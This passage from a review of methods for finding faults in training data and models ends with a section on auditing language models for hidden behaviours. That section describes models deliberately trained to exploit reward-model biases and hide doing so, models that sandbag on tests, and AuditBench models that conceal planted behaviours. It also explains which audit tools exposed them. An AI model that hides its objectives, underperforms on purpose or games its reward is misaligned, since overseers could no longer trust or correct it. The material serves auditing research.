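Self-influence was no better than the loss, and TracIn did worse than the loss measured early in training, before the model had memorised the errors. An engineer who controls the training run therefore has little reason to use an attribution method to find these errors. There is more reason to use one when only the finished model is available, and the label-swap audit looks promising there. But the paper is preliminary, and the researchers were testing their own method. They also computed self-influence without the Hessian, so the comparison does not show how well Koh and Liang's full formula would have done.

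Pickler and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion, though they did not test influence functions. No method was best in every setting, but one did consistently well. It averages the model's predicted probabilities for an example throughout training, then compares the average for the assigned label with that of the most probable other label. Like the early loss, it uses predictions made before the model memorised the labels.

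Wrong labels were harder to find in text. Li and colleagues fine-tuned three language models to classify news articles, film reviews and pairs of sentences, with about 40% of the labels wrong. On the finished models, the loss and self-influence each had an average AUC of 0.56 over nine settings, hardly better than guessing. The label-swap audit reached 0.72 and TracIn 0.76. Most of the errors in these tests were labels flipped at random, which are usually easier to find than mistakes that follow a pattern.

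### Mistakes that follow a pattern

All these methods judge each label against the bulk of the data. They can catch the error when annotators mislabel a few trucks as cars, because the other trucks are labeled correctly. If annotators make this mistake often enough, the model learns to classify such trucks as cars, and the methods can miss the error.

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes this problem in a widely used collection of 400,000 document images. Nobody had defined the boundaries between categories, so annotators made the same kinds of mistake throughout the collection, including the test set. A model trained on it was confident in the wrong labels, and confident learning did not reveal them. The audit concluded that only human review could establish the error rate.

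Li and colleagues created a milder version of the problem by moving 40% of the labels in certain classes to one similar class. Confident learning had an AUC of 0.919 with 10 classes, but only 0.691 with 100. The label-swap audit did better, with AUCs of 0.992 and 0.935. But if most trucks had the label "car", the few correct labels would look like the errors. No score based only on the data could then identify the right convention, so the engineer would need a definition of a truck.

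### Foreign images and unsafe text

*A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides, 2025) tested four scores based on TracIn, including self-influence. Self-influence was the best of the four at finding randomly flipped labels, though it did worse when few labels were wrong. To test for contamination, the paper added pictures of clothing to a collection of handwritten digits and gave them a digit label. It also tested images with altered brightness or added stripes. None of the scores could find the clothing or the corrupted images, even though self-influence put 10 first in the small case because 10 was unusual.

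The network classified the foreign pictures with 100% accuracy, which probably explains the failure. A single unusual number has a large effect on an estimate, but a group of similar unusual pictures with the same label is easy to learn, and once the network has learned them they have almost no influence. Myrtakis and colleagues calculated influence using only the last layer of each network, so a fuller calculation might do better.

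For language models, text that teaches unsafe behaviour is a more pressing kind of contamination. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary chat examples. They gave each attribution method some other unsafe examples, and the method ranked the training data by how much each item affected the model's behaviour on those examples. In a harder version, the ordinary data also included polite refusals of dangerous requests. The scores below are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A perfect ranking would score 1, and a random one below 0.01.

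| Method | Ordinary data | With refusals added |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| LESS, a gradient method designed for language models | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Similarity of internal representations | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| WildGuard, a ready-made safety classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |

All the methods did far better than chance, but comparing the model's internal representations of two texts beat both gradient methods and took less computation. When the data included refusals, the safety classifier was by far the best. The attribution methods failed to distinguish refusals from the unsafe answers they resembled, although training on refusals has the opposite effect. Jiao and colleagues also found that removing the 30 examples LESS ranked highest and retraining made the model safer. They did not test TRAK.

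Attribution did somewhat better at tracing a false statement to its source. Jiao and colleagues changed names in the training documents, for example from Microsoft to Google, so that a search for matching words would no longer find the right documents. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient similarity placed 58% of the relevant documents in its top 50 results, compared with 55% for representation similarity and 24% for word search. With the larger model, gradient and representation similarity both found about 63%.

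In both tests, the user starts with a known problem, either examples of unsafe text or a false answer, and the methods find related training data. They offer no obvious way to search a dataset for a kind of text that nobody has thought to worry about.

### Searching text for unexpected links

Sparse autoencoders come closer to that kind of search. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses them to study datasets instead of the model that produced or learned from the data. The method passes each document through a "reader" language model and records which labelled autoencoder features become active anywhere in it, tagging the document with a subset of about 61,500 features.

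To find possible spurious correlations, they look for pairs of features that occur together more often than chance would predict. Their measure is normalised pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{NPMI}(i, j) = \frac{\log \frac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\log p(i,j)}$$

Here $p(i)$ is the share of documents with feature $i$, and $p(i,j)$ is the share with both. The NPMI is 0 if the features are independent and 1 if they always occur together. If each feature appears in 2% of documents and both appear in 1%, the NPMI is about 0.70. Many of the highest-scoring pairs are uninteresting, such as "dog" and "pet", so the method drops pairs whose labels have similar meanings.

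Jiang and colleagues tested the autoencoder method by adding ten artificial texts with a planted correlation, such as Croatian text full of emojis, to 990 ordinary ones. The method recovered the planted correlations. A language model that read the same texts and listed correlations found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts. In real internet comments, the autoencoder method found a correlation between offensive language and mentions of race, gender and religion. It also found many correlations that are real but harmless, so the user has to decide which ones matter. For example, in a large collection of web text, question-and-answer formats were correlated with software because one of the sources was a programming help site.

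Their best example concerns Tulu-3, a language model built on Llama-3.1-8B. Its post-training data, used to teach it to follow instructions, consist of prompts paired with model answers. In a sample of 10,000 pairs, features for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompt tended to appear with a feature for "hope" in the answer. The researchers then read the pairs and found that many answers to mathematics problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct".

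They tested the model because a link in the data does not show that the model learned it. They compared mathematics prompts whose answers had the phrase with those whose answers did not, which suggested five properties that might trigger it. They then wrote new prompts that varied these properties and ran them through Tulu-3. The model used the phrase when a problem had several parts and involved a character. Some programming questions with the same properties also triggered it. A different version of Llama-3.1-8B, which had not been trained on this data, never used the phrase.

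This is unusually good evidence of discovery, since nobody had to suggest the word "hope" in advance, and the new prompts and the comparison model make a coincidental link unlikely. The habit may not be a fault, though, because the phrase came from a formatting instruction given to the model that generated the data, and Tulu-3's developers may not have minded it. The same procedure could presumably find a more harmful habit, but this case does not test that.

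The available features also limit the search. The company that trained this autoencoder had removed many features related to harmful content, which could hide some of the faults an auditor most wants to find. And a method that looks for links between features will not detect when a feature that should be in the data is missing.

### Groups that are missing

Koh and Liang came close to testing for a missing group. They trained a model to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, 3 of whom had returned. The researchers removed 20 of the children who had not returned, so 3 of the remaining 4 were children who had. The model then made many mistakes on children in the test set. Its weights did not reveal the cause, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one for being a child. But when the researchers calculated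 the influence of every training example on one of these mistakes, the four remaining children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

The search worked because it started from a mistake on a child and four children were still in the data. If the researchers had removed all 24, the method would have had no child to rank.

Myrtakis and colleagues made one class in a dataset rare, then searched for the rare examples without starting from a known mistake. Their scores found the rare examples in a dataset with two classes but mostly missed them in two datasets with more. Self-influence did better in the earliest stage of training, and on one of these datasets it found all the rare examples after the first pass. However, the models they checked got almost every example of the rare class wrong, so measuring accuracy separately for each class would have exposed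 the problem without an explanation method.

To find a group that is entirely missing from the training data, an engineer needs something to compare the data with. Jiang and colleagues also used autoencoder features to list the differences between two collections of text, and the lists largely matched known differences in film genre and tone. Comparing training data with a sample of what users send might reveal a missing group in the same way, but they did not try this.

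The table shows which methods researchers have tested on each kind of fault, including Adebayo and colleagues' small trials of influence functions. "Gap" again marks a combination that none of these studies covered. None of the studies tested for leaked test questions.

| Method | Wrong labels | Spurious correlations | Missing groups | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions and TracIn | Success on simple data; self-influence is weak once a network has memorised the errors | Responded to planted signals when the test image contained one | Success from a known mistake; otherwise mixed on rare classes | Missed foreign and corrupted images; partial success on unsafe text |
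| Data valuation | Success, varying by method | Gap | Gap | Corrupted features only, varying by method |
| Training loss and confident learning | Success on scattered errors; weaker on consistent ones | Gap | Gap | Gap |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Gap | Success on planted links and in Tulu-3's data | Gap | Gap |

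## How does an explanation lead to a confirmed and repaired fault?

When Jiang and colleagues found the word "hope" in Tulu-3's answers to mathematics problems, they read the examples, formed a hypothesis and tested it with new prompts. Removing this pattern would also have required changing the data or the model and then testing again. Researchers have automated parts of this process, mostly for spurious correlations.

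### Grouping heat maps

An engineer who reads heat maps one at a time may never reach an image that contains the fault. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues, who reported the watermark in the horse photographs, introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts large numbers of heat maps into groups so that a person can inspect a few examples from each. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe the procedure. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues that had nothing to do with the sums.) It has five steps:

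1. Compute a heat map for every image with layer-wise relevance propagation. Shrinking the maps makes the later steps faster and often more reliable.
2. Measure how similar each map $h_i$ is to its nearest neighbours, for example with $s_{ij} = \exp(-\|h_i - h_j\|^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. All other pairs get a similarity of zero.
3. Put the similarities in a matrix $S$ and compute $L = I - D^{-1}S$, where $D$ contains the row sums of $S$. The eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues give each map a short list of coordinates.
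4. Group the maps by these coordinates with an ordinary clustering algorithm, or plot them and look for groups.
5. Inspect images from each group and decide whether the model has a good reason for its predictions.

Suppose that of four heat maps, A and B highlight a watermark, while C and D highlight a horse. The similarity is 1 within each pair and 0 between maps from different pairs. The two smallest eigenvalues of $L$ are then both zero, and their eigenvectors can be written as (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Each map's coordinates are its entries in the two eigenvectors, so A and B are both at (1, 0), C and D are both at (0, 1), and any clustering algorithm will separate the two pairs. In a real example, Delzer and Bender coloured half of the handwritten zeros in a dataset red and left all the other digits white. SpRAy split the zeros into two clear groups, one recognised by the model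 from colour and the other from shape.

A group of heat maps suggests a fault but doesn't confirm it. Clark and colleagues found that heat maps can highlight a watermark even when the model was never trained on one, so a group may just be the photographs that have a watermark. To confirm the fault, an engineer could paste the watermark onto pictures of cars and check whether the model now classifies them as horses.

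Steps 2 to 4 would work with any explanation that is a list of numbers, whatever the fault. Computing the heat maps is more restrictive, because a fault that doesn't change them can't form a group. An ordinary heat map cannot separate features that overlap in the image, such as a colour cast and a background texture, so Delzer and Bender recommend using relevance scores from deeper layers for such features. The last step always requires someone who knows the subject.

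### Removing a feature from the model

Anders and colleagues followed SpRAy in 2022 with a family of repair methods called class artifact compensation, or ClArC. These methods need some images of one class with the unwanted feature and some without it, which an engineer can label by hand or take from SpRAy's groups. The methods use these images to find the direction in the model's activations that corresponds to the feature, as TCAV does. To make this direction less sensitive to noise, Pahde and colleagues later proposed calculating it from the covariance between the activations and the presence of the feature, much as the Pattern method does.

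The projective version, P-ClArC, adds a step inside the network that replaces the activations $a$ with

$$h(a) = (I - vv^\top)a + vv^\top z$$

where $v$ is the direction of the unwanted feature, scaled to length 1, and $z$ is the average activation for images without the feature. For example, if there are two activations and the watermark affects only the second, then $v = (0, 1)$. With $z = (1, 0.2)$, an image with activations (3, 5) becomes (3, 0.2). The later layers then treat every image as if it had no watermark.

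A newer version, RR-ClArC, leaves the activations alone and trains the model further with a penalty on its sensitivity to the feature:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \lambda\,(\nabla_a f \cdot v)^2$$

Here $f$ is the model's output, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the penalty counts against accuracy.

Both versions depend on finding the right direction. If the watermark's direction overlaps with that of a useful feature, P-ClArC will also remove some of the useful information. It applies the same correction to every class, so if it removes background water as a cue for a species of duck, it also removes a good cue for "lake". RR-ClArC can limit the correction to chosen classes. Neither version is designed to fix wrong labels or supply a missing group.

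### Repairing a model with counterfactuals

Heat maps are poor at showing that a model relies on an object's size, on overall colour or on the absence of something. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) instead uses counterfactual images, in a method called counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD).

Suppose a classifier is meant to recognise smiles, but most of the smiling faces in its training data have a bold watermark. An image generator takes a face that isn't smiling and makes small changes until the classifier predicts "smiling". A teacher, who may be a person or another model, then checks the result. If the mouth has changed to a smile, the new prediction is justified. If only the watermark has become bolder, the teacher labels the image "not smiling", and it goes into the training data.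 Retraining the classifier on many such images teaches it that bold watermarks also occur on faces that aren't smiling.

The teacher needs to recognise a smile but doesn't need to suspect the watermark. This makes CFKD more useful than ClArC against an unknown spurious correlation, provided the generator can produce the relevant change. The generated images can also supply a combination of features that never occurs in the training data, whereas ClArC needs at least one class that contains images both with and without the feature.

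Because held-out images may also contain the spurious correlation, Bender and colleagues measure progress by the fraction of counterfactuals that the teacher accepts, which they call feedback accuracy. This metric covers only the changes that the generator makes, so a high value is weak evidence about features the generator never alters.

### How well do the repairs work?

Delzer and Bender compared CFKD, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC with two repair methods that don't use explanations. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group, where a group is a combination of class and spurious feature, such as smiling faces with a faint watermark. Group DRO trains the whole model with extra weight on the groups where it does worst.

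They used five image datasets:

| Dataset | What the model should predict | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
| Smiling | Whether a celebrity is smiling | How opaque a watermark is |
| Blond | Whether a celebrity is blond | Sex |
| Camelyon17 | Whether tissue contains breast cancer | Colour cast from the hospital's equipment |
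| Follicles | Stage of an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

For each of the first four, they made two versions, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the spurious feature matched the class in 98% of images. In the asymmetric version, the feature was evenly split in one class but had the same value in 98% of the other. The rarest groups therefore had 8 training and 2 validation images each. The follicle images naturally contained a spurious correlation, so the researchers left them unchanged.

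Ordinary validation did not reveal the problem. On the symmetric tissue dataset, the unrepaired model was 99% accurate on validation images but 55.3% accurate on a balanced test set, and only 9.2% accurate for the worst group.

The figures below are the study's results averaged over the nine settings. "Group average" is the mean of the accuracies for the four groups. All the methods except CFKD had the correct group labels.

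| Method | Group average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| DFR | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

CFKD had the best group average in six of the nine settings. It was the only method that helped much on the hair-colour images, where the spurious feature, sex, is a complicated mixture of visual cues. No method was reliable everywhere. On the asymmetric tissue dataset, CFKD left the group average unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Group DRO, which uses no explanations, raised worst-group accuracy to 75.6% on the same dataset.

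There are two reasons for caution about CFKD's lead. Both researchers helped write the 2025 paper on CFKD, so this is not an independent test of it. The teacher was a model they had trained on balanced data, and an engineer with only biased data would not have such a teacher. A human teacher would have had to judge about 4,000 images for each 1,000-image dataset, because the method produced four counterfactuals for each training and validation image. For the tissue images, that person would probably have to be a pathologist.

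The strong results that earlier studies reported for DFR and Group DRO did not hold in Delzer and Bender's tests. On the asymmetric smiling dataset, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 1.0% to only 1.5% and slightly lowered the group average. This test was harder than the earlier ones, which had hundreds of training images for the rare groups. DFR's developers also recommend setting aside images for the repair, but Delzer and Bender reused training images to give every method the same data, which left DFR with 32 images in the eight artificial settings. However, an earlier finding that RR-ClArC usually outperforms P-ClArC held in eight of the nine settings.

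### When nobody has labelled the groups

Four of the five methods require labels showing which images have the spurious feature. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the experiments with labels from SpRAy. This was the most difficult step in the workflow. They tried several layers, ways of preprocessing the maps and clustering algorithms, and also looked for groups by eye, but could not get good enough labels in four of the nine settings, including both hair-colour datasets.

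The researchers knew what the spurious feature was in every case. In some of the settings where SpRAy worked, it needed so much adjustment that they doubt someone without this knowledge could have achieved the same result. SpRAy can still reveal an unsuspected fault when the groups are as clear as those for the red zeros, but these experiments give little reason to rely on it for subtler features or very rare groups.

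Repairs based on imperfect labels could also make the model worse. On the follicle images, RR-ClArC raised the group average from 72.5% to 79.8% with the correct labels but lowered it to 68.8% with SpRAy's. In a few cases, SpRAy's labels gave better results than the correct ones. Delzer and Bender attribute this to the tiny validation groups, which make it hard to choose the best version of a repaired model. With two images in a group, measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

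Engineers need to test a model again after repairing any type of fault, but the test data depend on the fault. A balanced test set can show whether a model still relies on a watermark, but only if someone has identified the watermark and collected enough images of the rare combinations. An engineer with only 10 such images would often do better to collect more than to try another repair method.

### Removing concepts from the model or the data

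Other recent methods let a person delete an unwanted concept. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) studies models that first score an image on a list of concepts, then predict the class from those scores alone. An expert can read the list and mark the concepts that shouldn't matter, such as "beach" in a model that classifies birds. The expert doesn't have to suspect "beach" beforehand, as long as the model has learned it as a recognisable concept.

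Deleting the concept may not be enough, because other concepts may contain some of the same information, and a model that relied heavily on backgrounds may not have learned enough about birds. Enouen and Galhotra's method, CBDebug, therefore uses the model's own scores for "beach" to estimate which training images have the unwanted feature, then retrains the model with different weights on the images.

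To calculate the weights, it makes a copy of the data with the class labels shuffled, which breaks any link between background and class. It then trains a second classifier to estimate the probability $\eta$ that an example came from the shuffled copy. Each image gets the weight

$$u = \frac{\eta}{1 - \eta}$$

For example, suppose half of the birds are waterbirds, half are landbirds, and 95% of each appear on the matching background. Waterbirds on water make up 47.5% of the real data but 25% of the shuffled data, so they get a weight of $0.25/0.475 \approx 0.53$. Waterbirds on land make up 2.5% of the real data and also 25% of the shuffled data, so they get a weight of 10. After weighting, the two groups have the same total weight.

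A few images with very large weights can make training unstable, so CBDebug also alters some of the common images, for instance by adding a picture of bamboo to a waterbird on water. Enouen and Galhotra tested the method with feedback from real users and from a language model. They report that it improved worst-group accuracy by up to 26% over the original model, but this is the best case and doesn't show the typical improvement. The expert must keep or remove each concept for the whole task, so CBDebug, like P-ClArC, has difficulty with a feature that is spurious for one class and useful for another.

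The weighting would work for any spurious feature that the model scores as a separate concept. Reading the list can reveal other problems, such as a missing medical sign, but deleting concepts and reweighting images wouldn't add it.

Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, remove the feature from the training images themselves. Their method, DictXAI, describes each image as a combination of patterns from a dictionary. For an image $x$ and patterns $d_j$, it finds the amounts $\alpha_j$ that minimise

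$$\frac{1}{2}\Big\|\sum_j \alpha_j d_j - x\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\alpha_j|$$

This is close to the objective of a sparse autoencoder, but the patterns are pieces of the image instead of features inside the model. The method keeps a remainder, the part of the image that the patterns don't reproduce, so the model still receives the original image. Attribution methods can then score each pattern's contribution to the prediction. Subtracting $\alpha_j d_j$ removes pattern $j$ from the image.

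The researchers added a watermark to every handwritten 6 in a training set, using a stripe, a dotted line in varying positions, or a small signature. They then learned a dictionary of patterns from the contaminated images, removed those whose heat maps overlapped most with the watermark, and trained a new model. For all three watermarks, the new model's best accuracy was within 0.7 percentage points of that of a model trained on clean images. Four of the five other explanation methods failed to improve on the contaminated model for the stripe and the dotted line, partly because removing those methods' features distorted the digits.

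Unlike repairing one model, cleaning the data benefits every later model trained on it. But this experiment tested only the repair, not the discovery of the fault. In place of a person, the researchers used a mask that marked the watermark's position. They also chose how many patterns to remove by checking accuracy on test images in which the watermark was equally common in every class. An engineer who had this mask and these test images would already know about the fault.

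### Proposing and testing shortcuts in text

*UNMASK* covers more of the process than the image methods, from proposing suspect cues to testing the repaired model. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes cues, which are surface patterns that shouldn't decide the answer. It writes each cue as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text, for example by checking whether a sentence contains "never".

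The program then runs every pattern on the training data and keeps those that are clearly associated with a label. It looks for associations in one part of the data, checks them in another, and corrects for the number of patterns it has tried. It measures the strength of an association with an odds ratio, which is 1 when the pattern and the label are unrelated. In MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, the odds ratio between "never" and the contradiction label is 2.86.

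After screening the patterns on the classifier's predictions, *UNMASK* tests them with counterfactuals. A language model rewrites texts to remove a pattern while keeping the meaning, and a different language model checks each rewrite. *UNMASK* confirms the fault if the classifier's probability for the suspect label falls by a clear margin. In a check of 100 accepted rewrites, the original text's correct label still applied to 94.

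The method selected ten patterns in MNLI and tested whether BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, relied on them. It confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. One rejected pattern paired "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. An audit of the data alone would have ranked this pattern as a serious problem because it had an odds ratio of 10 with the contradiction label, but neither model relied on it.

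Film reviews served as a control, because words such as "great" are strongly associated with positive reviews but are also part of what the model is supposed to recognise. Across two collections of reviews, 13 word patterns had enough examples to test, and the method confirmed none of them as a fault. This is encouraging, but it is a small test of false alarms with one model.

The same code that describes a pattern can sort the training data into groups for a repair. In a dataset of online comments, six of the ten patterns contained words for demographic groups, such as religions or races, that the classifiers had linked with toxic comments. These patterns included six of the eight identities that people had labelled in the dataset, all but "male" and "female". Using the patterns as groups for DFR raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, close to the 70.1% that an earlier study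 reported for DFR with groups labelled by hand.

Discovery accounted for some of that gain. With the same repair and filter, groups based on single words statistically linked to a label reached 68.2%. Before filtering, the word list contained only insults and missed all eight identities. With a different repair method, however, the single-word groups did better than *UNMASK*'s, so a better list of faults does not guarantee a better repair. The best repair also changed with the task. DFR worked best on the comments but did not help on MNLI, where another method raised BERT's accuracy by 12.6 percentage points on a test designed to catch models that rely on shared words.

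*UNMASK* had no list of faults to work from, so it comes closer than most methods to finding unsuspected ones. Still, researchers had already documented the main faults in MNLI, and the language model that proposed the patterns may have been trained on text describing them. A stronger test would use a new dataset with a fault that no publication describes.

The statistical filter and the rewriting test also work for any other fault that someone can express as a yes-or-no rule about the text, such as its length, formatting or combinations of words. The method found many such patterns in RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected chatbot answers, but there was no model to test them on, so they are known only as associations in the data. The method cannot find a shortcut based on topic or writing style if no simple rule describes it, and it does not detect problems such as having too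 few examples of a class. Rewriting a text can change more than the pattern, and it removes several patterns at once if they occur together, so the measured effect may overstate what any one pattern does.

### What practitioners do with explanations

In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) watched 18 machine-learning practitioners look for faults, whereas the 2026 survey asked people how they use explanations. Each practitioner had about an hour to decide whether a classifier for ten bird species was ready for use, and what to fix if it wasn't.

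The researchers had planted several faults. Every training image of a Gila woodpecker contained a cactus, and no other training image did. The model had also learned to recognise hooded mergansers by the water around them. The training images of pine grosbeaks showed only red males, so the model confused the yellow females with American goldfinches.

Participants used an interface that combined SmoothGrad heat maps with written features. For the written features, crowd workers had labelled the highlighted areas with terms such as "cactus", and software had counted how often each term appeared with each prediction. The interface also showed the model's errors for each pair of species and listed the features an expert would use to identify each bird.

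Two-thirds of the participants successfully identified faults. On average they found 3.5 faults with suitable corrections, and at least one experienced participant found seven. A fault without a correction counted as half. Participants with little experience of image models found fewer, and some did not know where to start. Three experienced participants found fewer than two because they did not want to look for faults by examining features. One of the three was interested only in faults that nobody had thought of, which the researchers had excluded from the tool's scope.

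Most participants began with the table of errors, chose two species that the model confused, and compared heat maps for correct and incorrect predictions. They used the written features to check whether a pattern held across many images, or started with those features and then looked at individual heat maps. In earlier interviews, where practitioners had fewer explanations, most had not checked their hypotheses. Only half of the participants used the search function, which let them test a suspicion directly.

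Starting from errors can miss faults that don't produce errors in the test data. If every test image of a merganser shows water, the model can label the bird correctly by relying on the water, and the table of errors shows nothing unusual. Participants did not think to look for such cases until the researchers prompted them, although some noticed one by accident while investigating something else. A few found surprising words such as "water" by reading the written features for the whole dataset, which suggests that an overview is more useful for finding these cases than explanations of known errors.

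Some participants also reached wrong conclusions. One decided from a few images that the model relied too much on colour in general, then took more birds as confirmation without working out which colours and species were affected. Others assumed that whatever the model highlighted in a correct prediction must be a good feature. Several formed a theory from very few images and proposed a correction without checking it.

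The suggested corrections were often specific. Five participants proposed adding classes, such as separate ones for male and female pine grosbeaks. But nobody retrained the model, so the study does not show whether the corrections would have worked. Like the wolf and husky study, it also had no comparison group without explanations, so it does not show how many of the faults people would have found anyway. Neither study included a model without faults, so neither shows how often people would have tried to fix a good classifier.

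## Do interpretability tools find hidden behaviours in language models?

The practitioners who checked the bird classifier could start from a table of its errors. An auditor of a language model usually can't, because a chatbot that flatters its users or favours one country when discussing foreign policy can still do well on standard tests. The auditor doesn't know which behaviour to look for, which prompts will trigger it, or whether there is anything to find, so the task is close to open-ended fault discovery.

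Researchers have looked for hidden behaviours in a language model with black-box tools, which use only the model's input and output text, and with white-box tools, such as sparse autoencoders, which also use its internal activations. They compare these tools in auditing games, in which one team plants a behaviour in a model and other people try to find it without knowing what it is.

### The 2025 auditing game

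Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The objective they planted concerned reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training and so shape how it learns to answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team created this objective. They first trained a version of Claude on invented documents about a fake University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some of the biases were harmless, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. The team then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

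To win, the auditor had to find the common cause of the model's odd behaviours, which was that the model exploited what it had learned about reward models. Putting chocolate in an omelette recipe, for example, was only a symptom.

Four teams of researchers investigated the model. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the three teams that had the model's weights and a sample of its training data found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send prompts to the model and read its answers, and it did not find the objective despite extensive efforts.

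One successful technique was to make the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's. The model had been trained to conceal its objective only in the assistant's messages, so the simulated user sometimes revealed it. Researchers also found sparse autoencoder features related to the objective that activated even on innocuous questions.

The game showed that people can find a hidden objective if they have enough access, but not how much the white-box tools contributed, because the winning teams had both the weights and the training data, and only one team had neither.

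### Finding the fault or finding the documents

Later work suggests that the training data mattered a great deal. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an AI agent played the same game with chat, data-search and interpretability tools. It won only 13% of single runs and tended to fixate on early hypotheses. When the researchers pooled the findings of many runs, the success rate rose to 42%. The interpretability and data-search tools were both key to winning. These rates may be too high, because the researchers had used this game to develop the agent.

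Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount that agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the faulty model, including the documents about the fake paper, but not with one trained on data that lacked those documents. The autoencoder may therefore have worked as a complicated search engine for incriminating text. That could still help a developer who has the data, but it would be of little use against a fault that no document describes.

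To examine this, they trained a new sparse autoencoder only on generic text and gave it to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The autoencoder did not reliably raise the agent's success rate in any combination of tools. The agent found features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias, the idea that connected them. This fits the disappointing classification results that Peng and colleagues reviewed.

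Ordinary text search was much more effective. Agents that could search only the pretraining data often searched for "reward model" and found the fake paper almost immediately. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they mostly searched data from the later stages of training, where they expected the fault to have started.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the faulty model using Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. The model also exploited five of the biases that had been left out of its later training, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits. Having the model simulate the user's side of the conversation revealed information about reward-model bias in about 1.2% of samples in the original game, but the rate was close to zero in the replication.

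A publicly available sparse autoencoder, which had not been trained on the fake documents, had one feature that was active both on those documents and when the model added a country's population in brackets, used unnecessary decimal places, recommended films or encouraged people to vote. In the original Llama model, though, the same feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so its label would probably have misled an auditor. The researchers also already knew all the biases when they picked this feature from the 20 most active ones, and they are unsure whether it would have helped an auditing team.

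*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game in which auditors tried to identify models that deliberately underperform on tests. Sparse autoencoders were among the techniques that showed promise, but hindsight also limits this evidence because the researchers explored them only after the game, when they already knew which models were underperforming. The game had ten models and one team of auditors, too few to estimate how often any method would succeed.

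### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test, *AuditBench*, by planting 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as flattery, appear in many ordinary answers. Others appear only in particular contexts. One model withholds information from users who might harm animals, another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and a third subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

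The team planted each behaviour in two ways, training one set of models on 6,000 chats, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and another on 40,000 invented documents that described the model as having it. Many of the models readily disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the team trained each model further to stop disclosing it, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of the 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two levels of concealment.

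The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and change the model's general instructions, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one extra tool. After a fixed amount of investigation, the agent wrote ten predictions. A run counted as a success if another language model judged that at least one prediction matched the planted behaviour. The team ran the agent 16 times for each model and configuration, or 896 times per configuration.

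Three of the black-box tools changed how the agent could prompt the model. Prefilling let the agent choose the first words of the model's answer, user sampling made the model write the user's message, and text completion had the model continue text outside any conversation. Each of the three also had an assisted version, in which a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs and returned all the results at once. Petri, the remaining black-box tool, holds automated conversations with a model and looks for worrying behaviour. The agent could read 50 of these conversations or summaries of them.

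There were five white-box tools:

- The sparse autoencoder tool listed the most active features on 50 general prompts, after a language model had filtered out incoherent groups.
- The logit lens converted the activations of a middle layer directly into predicted words.
- An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, described them in words.
- Honesty steering added a direction to the activations that separates honest answers from dishonest ones.
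- Confession steering added a direction calculated from answers whose opening words invite a confession.

The table gives the overall success rates that the paper states.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary chat) | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, unassisted | 34.5–35.0% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
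| Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

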